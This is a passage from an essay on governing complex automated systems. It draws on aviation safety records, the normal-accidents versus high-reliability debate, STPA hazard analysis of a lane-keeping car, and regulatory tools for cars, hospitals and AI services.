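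The law can also settle some questions of responsibility before an accident, as Britain does by protecting the user-in-charge from prosecution for driving that the car did itself. The AI Act requires employers to give overseers support as well as authority, which could serve a similar purpose if regulators enforce it. If a recruiter with five minutes per applicant misses a garbled transcript, the employer who set the quota should bear most of the responsibility.

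## Can such systems be governed well despite their complexity?

Commercial aviation is the best reason to think that a complex system can be governed. Automation flies an airliner for most of a typical trip, and a mistake near the ground can cause a crash within seconds, but fatal accidents are extremely rare. Other industries could copy this success more easily if they knew what had produced it.

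### How safe is commercial aviation?

In July 2026, ICAO reported that scheduled airlines had made about 38 million flights in 2025 and had 85 accidents, four of them fatal. That is 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures. The accidents killed 387 people, 260 of them in a single crash.

Such small numbers vary a lot by chance. There were ten fatal accidents in 2024. Even if the risk had been the same in both years, a split at least as uneven as ten and four would occur about 18 per cent of the time. The rate for all accidents also varies from year to year. ICAO (2025) put it at 1.87 per million departures in 2023 and 2.56 in 2024, and it fell to 2.2 in 2025.

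The trend in airline safety is clearer over longer periods. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, there was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025. Flying is very safe by both IATA's count of eight fatal accidents in 2025 and ICAO's count of four. IATA's count is probably higher in part because it includes unscheduled flights.

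### Which practices deserve the credit?

People in aviation usually credit its safety to a group of practices, including independent investigation. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an accident happens must investigate it to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators such as the NTSB don't write the safety rules or run the airlines, so they are free to criticise both.

Confidential reporting also helps. In December 1974, after a misunderstanding about the approach to Washington, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976, NASA began running a national system to which pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes. NASA removes their names before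 sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

Airline pilots regularly use simulators to practise emergencies they may never meet in service. Standard procedures let two pilots who have never flown together know what to expect of each other. Aviation also changes slowly, and an aircraft type may fly for decades, which gives its operators time to learn its weaknesses.

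It is hard to measure how much each practice contributes. IATA reports that airlines on its safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The audit may help, but airlines that pass it may also have newer aircraft and fly to better airports.

| Region | Accident reports completed as required, 2019–2023 | Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 |
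|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 81% | 2.26 |
| North America | 78% | 1.33 |
| Europe | 75% | 1.11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 68% | 0.99 |
| North Asia | 67% | 0.18 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 67% | 1.01 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 60% | 2.02 |
| Africa | 19% | 9.37 |

Africa has the fewest completed reports and the most accidents, but among the other seven regions, those with more completed reports do not have fewer accidents. Investigations can still be useful, because a report on a crash in France can change aircraft all over the world, so a region benefits from other regions' work.

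Individual cases are better evidence because we can trace a finding to the change it produced. After Überlingen, ICAO told pilots to obey TCAS over a controller when the two conflict, and after the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors. But the earlier near-collision in Japan had exposed the same problem with TCAS, so investigation prevents accidents only if someone acts on the findings in time.

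Aircraft also gained better engines, weather radar and terrain warnings over the same decades. Aviation's record is therefore good evidence that people can govern a highly automated system well, but much weaker evidence that any one governance practice works.

### Are serious accidents inevitable?

Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, because operators have neither the understanding nor the time to stop a small failure from spreading. He wrote of Three Mile Island that "the system caused the accident, not the operators", a line quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019). He also argued that backups can make matters worse by adding complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a Michigan reactor where, in 1966, a piece of zirconium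 that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that some technologies were too dangerous to build.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong. Roberts had noticed that crews on Navy ships did risky technical work with few errors, according to Vanderbilt Business. The Berkeley group and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and electricity grids. They found that these "high-reliability organisations" gave safety a high priority, looked constantly for small problems, and had people check each other's work. On a carrier, at least three people share control over how the gear that catches a landing aircraft is set, and even the most junior sailor can call off a landing.

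*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) mainly criticises both sides for confusing reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. Reliable parts can make an unsafe system, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose parts all met their specifications. When its legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew would happen. In line with its requirements, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

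Leveson and colleagues also think Perrow classified whole industries too crudely. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated much lower, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some industries' complexity partly from how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

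The research on high-reliability organisations has a different weakness. Researchers chose organisations with good records and looked for what they had in common, so their work can't show that the same habits would succeed elsewhere. The organisations also had unusual advantages. They used stable technology that they understood almost completely, and safety was a large part of their purpose. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flights in bad weather with little consequence.

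Even the sailor's power to call off a landing works only because calling one off is nearly always safe when there is little other traffic. Leveson and colleagues note that pilots who broke off a landing at a busy airport have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

Dulac and colleagues go further and question Roberts's definition of a highly reliable organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. If something can go wrong every second, there are 86,400 chances of failure a day, so an organisation with a fatal accident every day could meet the definition.

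Leveson argues that engineers can choose how complex and tightly coupled to make a system. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how the sectors affect each other, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller usually has time to correct a mistake. These measures make aviation much less tightly coupled than it looks.

This is convincing, but more of Perrow's theory holds up than the dispute suggests. If aviation is safe because engineers loosened the coupling, then he was right that tight coupling is dangerous. One fatal accident in nine million flights is also consistent with the view that some accidents are inevitable. But Perrow wrongly treated a technology's complexity as fixed, and he said too little about how rare accidents could become. The useful question for a regulator is whether a particular design gives people enough time and information to recover.

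### Analysing a lane-keeping system step by step

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to answer that question before a system is built. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it looks for commands that would be dangerous, whether or not any part has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps, which can be illustrated with a car that keeps itself in its lane.

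The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to people or damage to the car. They then identify the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Leaving the lane unintentionally is a hazard even on an empty road, because a lorry could have been coming the other way. The analysts then reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, in this case that the car must not leave its lane unless the driver intends it to.

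Next, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The driver switches the lane-keeping system on and off, and the system steers the wheels, though the driver can also steer directly. Downward arrows represent commands, and upward arrows represent feedback, such as the icon that shows the driver whether the system is on. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* objects that putting the person at the top suits a supervisor in a control room better than a driver who shares the steering with the machine. The handbook allows for shared steering, since analysts can put two controllers side by side.

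In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe, considering four possibilities, shown here for the command to steer.

| How the command is unsafe | Lane-keeping system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Does not steer as the car drifts towards the edge of the lane | Does not steer after the system has switched off in a bend |
| Given when it causes a hazard | Steers back into the lane while the driver is avoiding a cyclist | Pulls against a correction that was keeping the car in its lane |
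| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Steers back after the car has crossed the line | Takes over after the car has left the lane |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Stops steering halfway round a bend | Lets go of the wheel before the system is steering again |

Last, the analysts work out scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command. Suppose the driver does not steer after the system has switched off in a bend. The car may have given no warning, or it may have only turned a green icon grey while the driver was watching the road. The driver may have seen the grey icon but thought the system was still steering. The analysts also look for cases where the right command has no effect, as when the driver turns the wheel on ice.

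The designers can derive a requirement from each scenario. For example, they might require the car to sound a warning before it stops steering, or to slow down if the driver doesn't respond. They can then repeat the analysis on the new design, since sudden braking could endanger the car behind.

### Does it find more than older methods?

Basnight (2025), in *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft*, compares STPA with two older methods. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis goes through the components one by one to identify what would happen if each failed. Because both deal mainly with failures, they could easily leave out the lane-keeping system that switched off, as designed, when its camera lost sight of the lane markings.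 A fault tree can include the driver as a backup, but it usually treats the driver's failures as independent of the system's.

*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts STPA to mode confusion and tries it on the Boeing 777 autopilot. As Basnight explains, the control structure separates the feedback the operator gets from the automation from the feedback that comes directly from the aircraft. It also shows what the automation uses to estimate the aircraft's state. Analysts can then look for points where the operator's understanding of that state might differ from the automation's estimate, especially when the automation changes mode without a command.

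Basnight also examines the crash of a V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors, in December 2000. A hydraulic line burst and set off a warning. The crew pressed a reset button, as their manuals advised, but each press made the flight computer change the angle of the rotor blades and the thrust. They pressed it nine times, and the aircraft went out of control. Analysts who treated the reset as a command could have asked when pressing it would be dangerous. But the Osprey and the 777 had crashed before these analyses, so neither case shows that analysts would have found the problem in advance.

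Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that, in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many others, and that it cost less. They add that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. This is a much better test than using an accident the analysts already know about, but Leveson invented the method and the handbook gives few details. However, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues got similar results from STPA and failure modes and effects analysis when they applied both to the same forward collision avoidance system.

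A longer list of scenarios is not necessarily better, because many may be trivial or nearly impossible. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) used STPA together with an older method that looks for deviations from a system's intended behaviour. Using both methods is sensible while the evidence is mixed.

### What the method cannot do

STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas consider this a strength because they think human and software errors do not follow the random pattern that a failure rate assumes. They also want designers to remove a dangerous command even if a backup would probably catch it. But an airliner's manufacturer has to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough, and a company that finds 500 scenarios has to decide which to fix first. STPA can rank scenarios by how bad the loss would be, but not by how likely it is.

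The results also depend on where the analysts draw the system's boundary. A team that modeled only one robotaxi and one remote assistant could correctly identify a late answer as a danger and still miss a backlog like the one in San Francisco. Including the whole fleet would make the team much more likely to notice it.

The analysis also has no natural stopping point. The list of four types of unsafe command is complete, but analysts can always add more circumstances and causes. If a driver misses a warning because they are tired, the analysts could go on to examine working hours, then the employer, then labour law. In practice, they stop when they run out of time or think they have found enough. A regulator who receives a finished analysis therefore needs to know what the team left out and why.

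Model checking can search a small part of the design completely, and experiments can measure how often people miss a warning. STPA is most useful for deciding what to check and measure.

### What other tools need in order to work

Simpler automation is the most direct remedy for mode confusion, and Dulac and colleagues think simpler, less tightly coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. But the manufacturer has to be willing to give up some convenience or efficiency, as in Eom and Lee's cruise control, which has only three modes.

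Designers can also make the remaining states easier to see. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) offer 14 guidelines for this. For complex and uncertain situations, for example, they recommend continuous displays that show how a value is changing, instead of a message that appears only when the value crosses a limit. They revised the guidelines with the help of 21 practitioners, so designers can probably use them, but this does not show whether operators make fewer mistakes as a result.

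Nuclear regulators review how a company designs for people, as well as the finished control room. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 12-part review model covers how the company divided the work between people and machines, how many staff it will need, how it will train them, and whether real crews can run the plant in a simulator. Such a review could catch a bad assumption before it becomes expensive to change. But it requires reviewers who understand human behaviour and have early access to the design, which is easier to arrange for a few reactors than for hundreds of new car models and apps. The crew tests are essential because a company can follow a good process and still produce a bad design.

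Staged permits let a company expand as it gathers evidence. California, for instance, has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering a service to the public. This works only if each stage can reveal the dangers of the next. A small trial would not have revealed the backlog in the hypothetical robotaxi fleet, so the regulator has to simulate the larger fleet or limit how fast it grows. The regulator also needs the power to move a company back a stage. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, leaving it able to test only with a safety driver.

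Requiring companies to report incidents can reveal problems that no single company would notice. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 systems. To compare companies, it would also need to know how far each company's cars had driven with the automation on, and all companies would have to define an incident in the same way. For this reason, the NTSB has urged NHTSA to standardise data collection. Without common data, the existing studies of automated vehicles, which vary in scope and results, are difficult to reconcile, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes.

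Compulsory crash reports also leave out most near misses, which often only the operator knows about. People are more likely to report near misses if they trust that they won't be punished, as in NASA's system.

In *Regulation fit-for-complexity*, Judge and Elahi argue for adaptive regulation, in which regulators expect surprises and change their methods as they learn. They describe a lightning strike in Britain in August 2019. The electricity network responded as its engineers intended, disconnecting more than a million customers for about 45 minutes. But the disturbance also tripped the control systems of 60 commuter trains, and half of them could not restart until a technician arrived. Railway companies cancelled 371 trains. An electricity regulator who looked only at the network might have counted its response as a success.

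Judge and Elahi are right that such problems cross the boundaries between regulators, but they go too far in saying that complex systems can only be navigated, not controlled. ICAO's fixed rule about TCAS, for example, removed a dangerous ambiguity. Adaptive regulation also needs limits, because a company can't plan for rules that may change at any time. The FDA's advance approval of planned software changes is a good compromise, since the manufacturer knows from the start what it may change and what tests the new version must pass.

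### What cars, hospitals and AI services lack

| Feature of aviation | Cars | Hospitals | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators train on the machine they use and requalify regularly | Most drivers pass one test, usually in a different car | Staff are well trained, but not always on each device | Most users have no training |
| Independent investigators examine serious accidents | The NTSB examines only a few crashes | Hospitals mostly investigate themselves | No established body does this |
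| Operators report near misses in confidence | Ordinary drivers have no such system | Many hospitals have one, but staff leave many incidents unreported | There are a few voluntary databases |
| Designs change slowly | Updates can change a car overnight | Equipment changes slowly, but software can change quickly | A model may change several times a year |

Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. Investigators could examine every fatal crash in which automation was steering. There would be far fewer of these than the tens of thousands of road deaths in the United States each year, which are too many to investigate as thoroughly as airliner crashes. Retraining every driver for every car would be far more expensive, so it makes more sense to require cars that an untrained person can understand.

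Safety is harder to measure in hospitals than in aviation. An airliner is supposed to land safely every time, but some patients will die even with perfect care, so a harmful device may not stand out. Leveson and colleagues also point out that doctors can't simply put safety first, because they often have to choose between the risk of a treatment and the risk of going without it. Confidential reporting may therefore be especially valuable in medicine, since a nurse can describe a confusing pump even if no patient was harmed.

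AI services often keep detailed records of what users asked and what the system did, which is more than investigators have after most car crashes. But the company running the service usually controls them, and a user who acts on a wrong answer may never find out it was wrong. Independent investigators would need legal access to the records and strict rules to protect users' privacy.

Slow change may be the hardest feature of air traffic control to copy. Leveson and colleagues observed in 2009 that the system had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, mainly because attempts to introduce new technology had failed. The lack of change helped safety but limited how many aircraft the system could handle. Few companies in a competitive market would accept such a long wait, and patients would be worse off if it kept a better device from them. A company can get some of the same benefit by releasing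 each update to a small share of users first and waiting long enough to see how they adapt.
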